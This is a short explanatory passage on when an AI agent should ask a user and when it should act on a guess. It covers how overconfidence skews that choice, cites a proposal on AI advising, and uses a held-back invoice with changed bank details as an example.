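Stating the guess is best in the first case because the user will probably read the note and correct the mistake. If the user often overlooks such notes, asking is better unless waiting for the answer would delay the work. In the last case, stating the guess doesn't prevent any harm because the customers already have the wrong report by the time the user reads the note.

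Overconfidence can keep an agent from asking here too. If it estimates the risk of error in the last case at 5% when the true risk is 20%, it will expect guessing without asking to waste three minutes on average, when the true average is 12.

The same considerations apply to advice, where a wrong assumption may lead someone to a bad decision. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that an AI should often ask about a person's situation first, but give a recommendation when it has enough context and the person wants one.

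For each part of a task, an agent can decide separately whether to ask or act. For example, it can pay routine invoices while it holds back one with new bank details and asks the user about it.
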